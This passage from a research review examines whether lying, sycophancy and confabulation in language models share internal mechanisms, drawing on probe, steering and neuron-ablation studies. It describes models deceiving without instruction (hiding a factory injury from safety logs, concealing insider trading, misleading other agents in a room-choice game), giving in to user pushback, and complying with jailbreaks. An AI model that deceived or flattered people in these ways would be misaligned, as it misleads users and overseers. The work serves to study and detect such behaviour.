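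The separation of praise from agreement is convincing. But two shared signals, one for agreement and one for truth, could explain why the two kinds of agreement separate. Suppose a reply's activation is (a, τ), where a is +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and τ is +1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1), genuine agreement is (1, 1), and the two kinds of disagreement are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement and (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement, which are perpendicular. In early layers, before the truth signal forms, both directions would be (4/3, 0).

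The same two signals would also allow selective steering. Suppose the model agrees with a claim when a + cτ is high, where c is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from τ raises this score by 2 for false claims and leaves it unchanged for true ones. So a model could have a general truth signal and still produce all of Vennemeyer and colleagues' findings about agreement. Those findings leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

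*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a vector that reduces sycophancy also reduces justified agreement. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", and counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. The vector was the model's average activation before disagreeing minus its average activation before agreeing.

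Before steering, the model agreed over 90% of the time both on the sycophantic topics and with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Steering reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with the facts by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets of directions. Buchan concludes that the vector captures agreement in general, and that it disrupts sycophantic agreement more easily than factual agreement.

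Six of the seven sycophantic topics in the experiment were matters of taste, so the different directions may reflect the difference between opinions and facts rather than between sycophancy and honesty. The result also depended on a prompt that asked the model to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. A model that will endorse either side of a question of taste may also have no view to misreport, in which case its agreement isn't strictly a lie.

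Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared sycophancy about opinions with sycophancy about facts in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the test conversations, the user objects after the assistant has corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the model either gives in or holds its position. The researchers trained probes and built steering vectors on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other.

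| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The probe rows give AUROCs. Steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

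The two kinds of sycophancy therefore look nearly the same in Gemma's activations but not in the other model's. This counts against any claim that language models in general have a single sycophancy mechanism, let alone one they share with lying. The comparison is weaker because another model wrote the assistant's first reply. The tested model was abandoning a position it had not taken itself, and may not have encoded whether the original correction was right. Baez and colleagues also read the activations at the end of the reply, so the similarity in Gemma may partly reflect the act of conceding, whatever the subject.

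The most direct test of whether sycophancy vectors affect truthfulness found a small effect. A 2023 forum post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, reported that a vector built from sycophancy data could raise or lower TruthfulQA scores, and suggested that opinion sycophancy and false answers about common misconceptions share a direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) later reported the size of the effect in Llama 2 chat models. Subtracting the vector raised the score by 0.02 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.01 in the 7-billion-parameter one, while adding it lowered the scores by 0.03 and 0.05 respectively.

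The signs of the effect are what a shared direction would produce, but Rimsky and colleagues describe the effect as small and in need of more investigation. They hypothesised that a sycophantic model gives the wrong answer when it expects the user to believe that answer. This would link lying and sycophancy through the model's guess about the user, without any shared representation of truth.

### Shared detection and separate decisions

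Most of these results are consistent with a language model that detects errors in much the same way whether it is judging a statement or answering a user, while a separate process determines its response. Shared error detection would explain why the same heads respond to wrong claims in both tasks. The separate process would explain why further training can change sycophancy without changing those heads, and why instructed lying uses fewer of them.

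*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes mid-layer heads that may be involved in the decision. Steering them made models less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Just before the model's second answer, these heads attended more to the user's words of disagreement. Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong. The two papers may therefore have found heads with different functions, with Pandey's responding to the error and the mid-layer heads to the user's objection.

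The disagreement with Ying and colleagues over probes may come from the same distinction. Probes that Pandey trained on sycophancy prompts recognised false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey suggests that the earlier probes failed because they were fitted to the full residual stream and picked up task-specific features, but Pandey's successful probes were also logistic regressions on the residual stream. More likely, the probes measured different things. Pandey's labels record whether the user's claim is wrong, and those of Ying and colleagues record whether the model's own reply is a sycophantic lie. A model could represent the first in a general way and the second differently for each kind of dishonesty.

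The evidence that lying and sycophancy depend on separate decisions is mostly indirect. It comes from differences in head rankings, directions and the effects of training. A direct test would remove a mechanism that controls one kind of dishonesty and measure the effect on the other. Huan and colleagues found 12 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal stops instructed lying. If sycophancy depends on the same decision, removing them should also make the model correct users more often on questions it can answer. If sycophancy is unchanged, the two behaviours have separate decisions in that model, even if they share a register. None of the experiments above removed those heads and measured sycophancy.

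## Whether confabulation belongs to the same mechanism

To lie, a model has to represent the truth, but a model that invents a population for Tiztoutine may not represent the true figure. In the t × d notation, t is then close to 0, and no value of d can produce a true answer. A model's honesty mechanism could therefore work perfectly while the model invents facts.

Under the wider definition of honesty, which includes self-knowledge, a model that doesn't know the answer can still be honest or dishonest about whether it knows. Confabulation could share a mechanism with lying if the model represents its own ignorance and conceals it.

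### Answering without knowing

A simple model shows how confabulation differs from an ordinary mistake. Let k be +1 if the language model registers that it can answer a question and −1 if it registers that it can't. Let c be the strength of its tendency to supply whatever the prompt asks for. Suppose it answers when k + c is positive and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

With c = 0.5, the model answers when k is +1 and declines when k is −1. It can still confabulate if k is wrongly +1, for example because an invented name resembles a familiar one. With c = 1.5, it answers every question, even when k is −1 because it doesn't know the answer. Only the second kind of confabulation resembles a lie, and neither involves t.

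The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports what looks like the second kind. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,369 questions, about 1,000 of them unanswerable. A probe on the last token of the question, at layer 15, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes). Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals hardly depended on the distinction the probe detected.

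The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than the ones it declined. If the model declined questions based on this direction, the declined ones should have been further towards that end.

The result is weaker evidence of concealed ignorance than it appears. Many of the unanswerable questions ask for opinions, predictions or hypothetical outcomes, and a model that discusses a matter of opinion isn't inventing a fact. The two classes also came from different sources, so the probe may have detected the style of the question. A small language model labelled the replies, and the post's author checked only 15 of them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the style problem by replacing the real entity in a factual question with a fictional one and leaving every other word unchanged.

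*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found a similar gap with questions about entities. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers don't say things for which they lack evidence, so someone who doesn't know which city a person was born in can retreat to a vaguer answer, such as the country. The models' activations indicated whether an entity was within their knowledge, but the models preferred specific answers either way. The paper suggests this may be because a model commits to a specific answer in its first few words and then has to finish the sentence. If so, the confabulation would not involve a decision to conceal ignorance.

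Models don't always show a gap between detecting that they lack an answer and saying so. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) studied a task where a model answers questions from a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer. They added candidate directions to the model's activations and chose one based on how much each changed the model's tendency to decline. They also used the chosen direction to classify questions as answerable or not. So at least for this task, one direction can both carry information about answerability and influence whether the model answers.

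### Familiar names and the decision to decline

Interventions can separate the register k from what happens after it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) did this in Gemma-4-12B, using questions about well-known, obscure and invented athletes. A direction at layer 30 tracks how familiar a name is to the model. Pushing far enough towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known athletes. Pushing towards "familiar" made it stop declining questions about obscure and invented ones. All outputs passed the paper's four automatic checks for degenerate text.

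A different direction, at layer 44, mostly suppresses refusals and leaves the familiarity signal unchanged. The paper concludes that the familiarity direction is not simply the refusal direction.

A researcher can therefore make this model confabulate in two ways. Pushing along the familiarity direction changes k, so the model treats an invented athlete as a known one, much as a person might misremember. Pushing along the later direction makes the model answer even though k still marks the athlete as unknown, which is closer to dishonesty. Both could produce the same answers, so counting invented answers would not distinguish them.

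These results come from large interventions on one model, the only one in the study that refused often enough to test. But even without intervention, the well-known athletes it refused to answer questions about mostly had lower familiarity readings (AUROC 0.955). That makes it more plausible that the model uses the signal in ordinary runs, although only removing the direction would test whether it needs the signal.

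### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The most ambitious attempt to connect confabulation with other failures comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They looked at individual neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A neuron here is one entry in the vector that a feed-forward network computes before it writes to the residual stream. They measured how much neuron j contributes at a token as

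contribution_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

where z_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is the vector it writes when its activation is 1, and h is the total output of the feed-forward network. A neuron that supplies a large share of the output scores close to 1.

They selected neurons in four steps:

1. They asked each model the same trivia questions ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining.
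2. They used another language model to find the words that stated the answer, and averaged each neuron's contribution over those words and, separately, over the rest of the reply.
3. They trained a logistic regression to recognise the answer words of wrong replies. Answer words from correct replies and all other words served as negative examples, which discourages the method from choosing neurons that respond to any factual claim.
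4. They penalised the regression for every weight it used, so that most weights became zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons (H for hallucination).

The selected neurons make up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model. On new trivia questions, a classifier using them was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, it was right 72% to 97% of the time in five models, but only 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

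The selection doesn't separate confabulation from honest error. It counts a model as hallucinating whether it gives the same wrong answer ten times, which is a consistent false belief by the definition in *The MASK Benchmark*, or ten different wrong answers, which probably means it is guessing. In the test on non-existent things, the only faithful reply is to decline the question or dispute its premise, so a classifier could do well by detecting whether the model is answering at all.

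### Scaling the neurons

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3. Setting α to 0 silences a neuron, and setting it to 3 triples its output. They did not report the effect on plain factual questions as a main result. Instead, they used four tests of compliance:

| Test | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| False premises | Answering a question about cats' feathers without pointing out that cats have none |
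| Misleading context | Adopting a fabricated claim from a passage in the prompt |
| User pushback | Giving up a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" |
| Harmful requests | Giving harmful information in response to a jailbreak |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those figures are percentage points per unit of α, going from silencing the neurons to tripling their activations raised compliance by only about 7 to 9 points. The rise was uneven. For example, as α increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often.

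Gao and colleagues propose that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so compromises truth, safety or integrity. On this account, a model invents an answer because it was asked for one, and the same tendency leads it to accept a false premise or give in to a user.

The pushback result helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the neurons make the model more assertive. An assertive model should accept false premises and invent answers, but it should also defend its first answer when a user objects, so giving in fits compliance better. The misleading-context test is weaker support, because a model that answers from the passage is following a reasonable instruction in the prompt.

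The neurons seem to exist before chat training. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted wrong answers in the corresponding base models, and chat training changed these neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining objective, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. Since a base model has no user to please, it more likely learns a tendency to complete a text in the expected form, which chat training could later turn into compliance with users.

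### What happened when others silenced the neurons

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether the neurons predict errors across subjects. The study used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks, covering trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and flaws in computer code. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. On other tasks, some tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions.

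Vaddi and Vaddi then scaled the neurons' output in three of the models, using 200 new questions per task. Silencing the neurons raised the rate of wrong answers by about two per thousand (0.0019), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.316). Tripling their output also had almost no effect. They conclude that the neurons' activity indicates hallucination but that changing it does not affect how often the models hallucinate, at least when so few neurons are changed.

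This is good evidence that the neurons don't control whether an answer is correct. It is much weaker evidence about over-compliance, which Vaddi and Vaddi acknowledge is a different measure. In five of their six tasks, the model chooses among fixed labels, such as whether a sentence about finance is positive or negative. It has little opportunity to decline, so a stronger or weaker tendency to supply an answer could hardly change the error rate. In the simple model above, lowering c doesn't change accuracy if the prompt doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. Choosing the wrong label is also not confabulation in the usual sense, so the poor transfer may reflect differences between the tasks more than differences between kinds of confabulation.

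Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original experiment. They applied a stricter version of the selection to Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, using three sets of open factual questions. The neurons again predicted wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.97 in Gemma. Silencing nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small drop but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

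If the neurons caused wrong answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen instead because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so a model that declined more often would have scored lower even if it invented less. That would fit the over-compliance account, but they didn't count refusals separately. Another possibility is that silencing damaged the model generally. Doubling the neurons' output also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%, and the random-neuron baseline was 48.2%, closer to the silenced figure than to the normal one. The effect specific to the selected neurons may therefore be only about one percentage point.

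*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) uses a judge to sort replies into six types, separating substantive answers from refusals, admissions of uncertainty and objections that the entity doesn't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific guess as a hallucination, even if the model says it isn't sure or the guess is right. This definition counts honest, hedged guesses as hallucinations, so an intervention could reduce hallucination by this measure without making a model more honest.

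### Why no neuron was universal

Cavus and colleagues found no neuron that the method selected on all three question sets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, the trivia and web-question sets shared one, and the biomedical and web-question sets shared none. This might mean that each subject has its own mechanism for confabulation, but the selection method could also produce this pattern from one shared signal.

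Suppose neurons A and B almost always fire together, and both predict wrong answers. A regression that penalizes every weight will usually keep one and discard the other, because the second adds almost nothing. Small differences in the data could lead it to keep A for trivia and B for biomedicine, so the two selections would have no neuron in common even though the signal was the same. Gemma's neurons are correlated in this way, since 19 of the 22 selections across the three sets had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron the method left out.

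The classifiers also transferred between all three question sets, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87, even where they used entirely different neurons. This suggests that the signal is spread over many neurons and partly shared across factual questions. The difference from Vaddi and Vaddi's weak transfer may be due to the tasks, since all three sets here ask the model to state facts in its own words. Neither result shows that the shared signal causes confabulation.

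O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for a shared signal in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They trained a linear probe to separate text supported by its source document from unsupported text, and report that a single direction transfers well. But the probe uses the activations of an observer model that checks finished text, whichever model wrote it. It can show that the observer detects an unsupported claim, not what happened inside the model that made the claim up.

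### Steering hallucination and sycophancy separately

If confabulation and sycophancy came from one mechanism, steering against either should reduce both. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, built a separate intervention for each. They added a detector to inference-time intervention that checks the user's latest message and turns on an intervention when it finds a false claim or pressure to agree.

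Steering made two models much harder to sway in tests where a user repeated a false claim about a patient's record with growing insistence. MedGemma-1.5-4B held out longer with steering in 551 of 600 conversations and gave in sooner in 12. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 487 and 48.

Tripathi and colleagues then scored how separate the two interventions were, from 0 to 100. Three of their four scores compare the heads, directions and subspaces involved. High scores on these three are weak evidence of separation, because small sets of heads rarely overlap by chance and random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. For the fourth, more informative score, they switched on one intervention at a time and checked whether it improved its own target without disturbing the other. MedGemma scored 79.31% and Gemma scored 50.00%, so steering one behaviour in Gemma often affected the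 other.

Their definition of hallucination limits what these results can show about confabulation. In a typical training example, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, and the model either answers that the record doesn't mention naproxen or agrees that the patient is allergic to it. The correct answer is in the prompt, so the failure is closer to sycophancy than to inventing a population figure. The separation in Gemma may be only partial because the two tests are similar. The clearer separation in MedGemma shows that even two closely related failures can respond to different interventions, as the two kinds of sycophancy did in Llama.

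### A tendency to satisfy the prompt

A tendency to supply what the prompt calls for (c in the simple model) is the best candidate for something that confabulation may share with lying and sycophancy. Gao and colleagues' scaling results support this most directly, and the other experiments are at least compatible with them. Work summarised in *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about non-existent concepts, also finds that training models to be helpful makes them decline less often, even when a question has no answer.

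A truth signal is a worse candidate for a mechanism that includes confabulation. The error-detecting heads that Pandey found in both sycophancy and true/false judgment respond to wrong claims, but a model that never learned a fact has nothing to compare its answer with. Inference-time intervention's gains on TruthfulQA don't settle whether confabulation belongs to the same mechanism, since they may come partly from the model answering more cautiously.

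Over-compliance is also broader than dishonesty, because a model can comply with a harmful request without saying anything false. If the H-neurons drive over-compliance, amplifying them should make a model lie more readily when the prompt asks for lies and answer more truthfully when the prompt demands the truth. A mechanism for dishonesty would increase lying under both prompts. None of the H-neuron experiments compared the two prompts.

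## Lies a model is told to tell and lies it chooses to tell

Most experiments on lying instruct the model to lie, so researchers can produce as many lies as they need and use the instruction to label them. Developers worry about lies a model tells without such an instruction, when misleading a user serves some goal from its prompt or its training. A general honesty mechanism would have to control both kinds of lie.

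Instructed lies are a poor basis for finding a general honesty mechanism, because a direction found from them may track the instruction instead of the lie. They may also bypass the computation that favours lying when a model lies without being told to, because the instruction already determines that the model should lie.

### Moving a direction from one kind of lie to the other

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a role and a fact, then asked about the fact. In one instructed example, the model runs a delivery fleet and knows that a delivery needed remote help, and the prompt tells it to fabricate an answer. Other versions told it to answer honestly or to omit the truth. In a spontaneous example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard injured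 a worker, and reporting the injury would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The prompt doesn't ask for a lie. GPT-4.1 mini judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive.

Luikham computed a difference-of-means direction for each setting. At layer 35, over the reply tokens, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 can share one component and differ in the rest, as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) do.

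A probe trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed replies with 98.0% balanced accuracy, while the best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89.3% on spontaneous replies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works on obvious ones. Much of the gap may instead reflect how hard the spontaneous replies are to classify. A probe trained on spontaneous replies reached 93.4% on new ones, compared with 100% for the equivalent probe on instructed replies. Measured against these figures, the probes kept 98% of the accuracy when moving from spontaneous to instructed replies and 96% when moving the other way.

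The asymmetry is much clearer when the probe also has to distinguish fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed lies labelled most spontaneous replies honest, and correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified at least 92% of the instructed replies in each class.

Steering transferred better the other way. Luikham subtracted directions of equal length at layers 19 to 32, and the judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication or omission. The table gives average scores, with the range across six random directions.

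| Replies | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Random directions subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 to 10.5 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7 to 59.9 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7 to 92.3 |
| Instructed, omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3 to 81.0 |

The instructed direction suppressed both instructed and spontaneous lies. The spontaneous direction suppressed spontaneous omissions about as well, but it left instructed lies at around 40. The pattern was similar for fabrication when the directions were added. Adding the instructed direction raised spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8 and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9, while random directions left it between 3.9 and 7.3.

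The table uses directions computed at the last token of the prompt, because directions computed from the reply, which had the cosine of 0.5, generally steered worse and did more damage to the model's text. At the last prompt token, the cosine between the two settings at layer 35 was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, so the shared component in the reply doesn't explain why steering transferred. Although directions computed at that token steered best, a probe there was little better than chance at predicting which spontaneous prompts would produce a lie (53.0% balanced accuracy).

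### What the flip rates show

The model rarely fabricated unprompted, so Luikham separately analyzed the spontaneous scenarios where it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. Random directions of the same length averaged 35%. The first two percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the two directions would differ by three scenarios. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 83% to 99% for the instructed direction and 69% to 95% for the spontaneous direction.

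Many of these lies were unstable, since steering in a random direction, which carries no particular information about lying, removed about a third of them. The average fabrication score under random steering stayed close to its normal value, so the steering probably also caused fabrications in scenarios where the model had been honest. The flip test counts only changes towards honesty because it starts from the scenarios with a lie. Instructed fabrications were much more stable, and random steering barely changed their scores.

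A flip rate therefore means little without a control. If every answer that a random push corrects would also have changed under the chosen direction, then the instructed direction corrected about 95% of the remaining answers and the spontaneous direction about 79%. Those effects are still large, but the random pushes also disturbed the model less than the chosen directions did. Luikham measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. It was 4.8 without steering, about 5.2 under random pushes, and 7.3 and 8.1 under the two fabrication directions. A random push that disturbed the model as much as those directions might flip more than 35% of the answers.

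Control rates are high elsewhere too. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, then asked for it. Suppressing two internal features related to secrecy made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously concealed it. Suppressing other pairs from the same short list of deception-related features worked 45.8% of the time on average. Because the model was told to conceal the word, the experiment also provides little evidence about lies a model tells for reasons of its own.

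Luikham's results come from one model, and a language model wrote the scenarios. In a sample of 120 replies, a human rater agreed with the AI judge about whether a reply was deceptive on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. An answer counted as flipped once its score fell below 50, so a reply that dropped the false statement but still hid the fact might have counted as honest.

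A further problem is that the instructed direction runs from "answer honestly" to "answer deceptively". Subtracting it may therefore act like a prompt telling the model to be honest, which could reduce spontaneous lying whatever its cause. The same explanation could apply to the other honesty directions that researchers have applied to new situations.

### Honesty steering in new situations

The MASK benchmark falls between instructed and spontaneous deception. In one of its prompts, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The prompt encourages a false answer but does not dictate one.

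Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on this benchmark. Their directions came from prompts asking the model to act as if it were honest or dishonest. They spread the push over the layers in a bell curve,

α_l = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

where l is the layer, μ is the middle layer and σ sets the width. The push has strength 1 in the middle and about 0.61 at a distance of σ layers.

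Honesty scores rose in all seven models, by 6.5 to 17.2 points. The method also beat single-layer steering in every model except Mistral-7B. The largest gain took Llama-3.1-8B from 20.8 to 38.0, so most of its answers under pressure were still not honest. The "random" version that Góral and colleagues tested used the same honesty direction and randomised only each layer's share of the steering. They did not test random directions, so it is unclear how much of the gain any disturbance would have produced.

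Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested one direction in several situations. They extracted it from 50 scenarios in which a user asks a model about a failure in an earlier session, such as a security flaw it missed in a code review. The honest and dishonest prompts were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. At each token, one version of their method measures ρ, the position of the activation h along the unit direction v. If ρ is below a cut-off, the method moves the activation to a fixed target:

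h' = h + (μ₊ + ασ₊ − ρ)v

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ over honest training replies. If the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5 and α is 12, every activation below the cut-off moves to 10 along v, and the others stay where they are.

In Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice lowered its score from 56.3% to 46.2%, but a direction taken from the model before that training still raised it to 79.4%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a comparable transfer for detection, from falsehoods about the prompt to false denials of a hidden goal the model acquired in training.

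Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in a version of the game Among Us, in which impostors lie to the other players to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. An impostor will usually lose if it stops lying or plays badly. The same method lowered Llama's scores on general ability tests, so win rates alone don't show how much of the change came from honesty.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) reused the method in a game that measures deception more directly. Four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three hold food, and an agent scores 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 if two share it, and 0 if three or more do. The fourth is a death room, where an agent loses a point, and only one agent knows which room it is. The prompt asks every agent to maximise its score and describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret, but does not instruct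 it to deceive anyone. Across eight frontier models, the informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs, with rates from 6% to 100%.

For the steering test, Qwen3.6-27B played the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B played the others. Each condition had 49 runs. The remaining runs at each strength showed honest behaviour or a mixture of the two.

| Condition | Runs in which the informed agent deceived others | Runs in which the informed agent had a food room to itself |
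|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86% | 80% |
| Steering, α = 0 | 67% | 76% |
| Steering, α = 12 | 35% | 71% |
| Steering, α = 24 | 4% | 35% |
| Steering, α = 36 | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% |

The dose–response pattern is good evidence that the vector reduces deception in a situation unlike the one it came from. It is less clear what the pattern shows about the model's ordinary behaviour. At α = 0, the method moves activations to the honest average, which the model reaches in normal use, and deception fell only from 86% to 67%. The near-complete effects required a target 24 or 36 standard deviations beyond that average. These standard deviations are for averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, so the pushes are smaller than the numbers suggest but probably still far outside the normal range.

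None of the six conditions used a random direction or instructed the model to be honest. A random direction would show how many of these lies were as unstable as Luikham's, and an instruction would show whether steering does anything that a sentence in the prompt does not. The honesty training in the last row used the same self-report scenarios and transferred almost as well as the strongest steering, so the scenarios may explain the transfer as much as any particular direction does. Casey and colleagues also count silence as deceptive when other agents need the information, which is a broader definition than saying something the model represents as false.

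### The sentence that commits a model to a lie

In all these experiments, researchers chose a direction in advance and pushed along it throughout the reply. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, instead looked for the moment when deception becomes likely. They tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, in five situations with an incentive to deceive: a card game with bluffing, directions through a maze, financial advice, used-car sales and a salary negotiation. They did not tell the models to deceive. The rules of each situation determined whether an answer was deceptive.

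Merrill and Srivastava cut off a model's reasoning after selected sentences and generated 50 continuations from each cut. If 20 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 40 of 50 after it, the sentence raises the rate of deception by 0.4. They call any rise above 0.3 a commitment juncture. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive traces contained one, depending on the model.

To find the attention heads involved, they copied head activations from an honest continuation of a text into a deceptive continuation of the same text. Using only the card game, they selected 8 to 128 heads, depending on the model, and at most 8.3% of the total. On new examples of the game, patching these heads lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4%. In the other four situations, patching the same heads lowered it by 31% to 77% on average, depending on the model, while patching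 random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

This is better evidence of generality than transfer between sets of trivia questions, because bluffing at cards and concealing a car's defects involve different subjects and reasons to deceive. It shows that the same heads matter in several kinds of spontaneous deception, but not whether they matter for instructed lies, since the model was never told to lie.

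The measure also has a weakness, because a patch from an honest sentence carries over that sentence's content, which could make the deceptive wording less likely without making the model more honest. As a control, Merrill and Srivastava patched in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, which had less effect. A stricter control would use activations from a sentence that states the same lie in different words.

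They tested behaviour directly in one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Adding an honest-minus-deceptive direction from the card game at the selected heads, for the first 50 tokens after the cut, lowered the rate of deceptive continuations from 63.0% to 51.9% across the five situations. Steering for longer might have a larger effect. The labels record actions, not intentions, so any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive, even if the model just chose badly.

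### Whether the aim to mislead began in the model

A model can produce a deceptive answer without preferring it, or prefer it without any goal of its own. Shkolnikov separates four inferences that researchers may draw too quickly:

1. Deferred commitment: a model reports an earlier choice, and the researcher concludes that it had already made that choice.
2. Selection: the model's output is false, and the researcher concludes that the model preferred it to the true one.
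3. Utility: the model prefers a false answer, and the researcher concludes that it does so because the answer misleads someone.
4. Emergence: the model deceives someone to reach a goal, and the researcher concludes that the goal or the strategy originated in the model.

In a test of deferred commitment, Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had picked, the models spread their answers across the ten, even though the history before the question was identical in every run, so they had not made a choice before the question. When the prompt fixed the secret choice beforehand, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

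In the selection test, the models mostly preferred the true answer to a question about a factual log. But where the sampling rule still allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, so some apparent lies may come from the random choice of a token. This matters for Merrill and Srivastava's method, which samples repeatedly from the same starting situation to collect honest and deceptive reasoning. Until the texts diverge, the model is in the same state in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish a future lie from a future honest answer.

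Shkolnikov also found evidence that whether an answer would mislead somebody can affect a model's preference for it. In the scenario, a trading agent had used inside information and was asked whether it had received any. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager receiving the report did not already know about the inside information. The effect depended heavily on the wording, at 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

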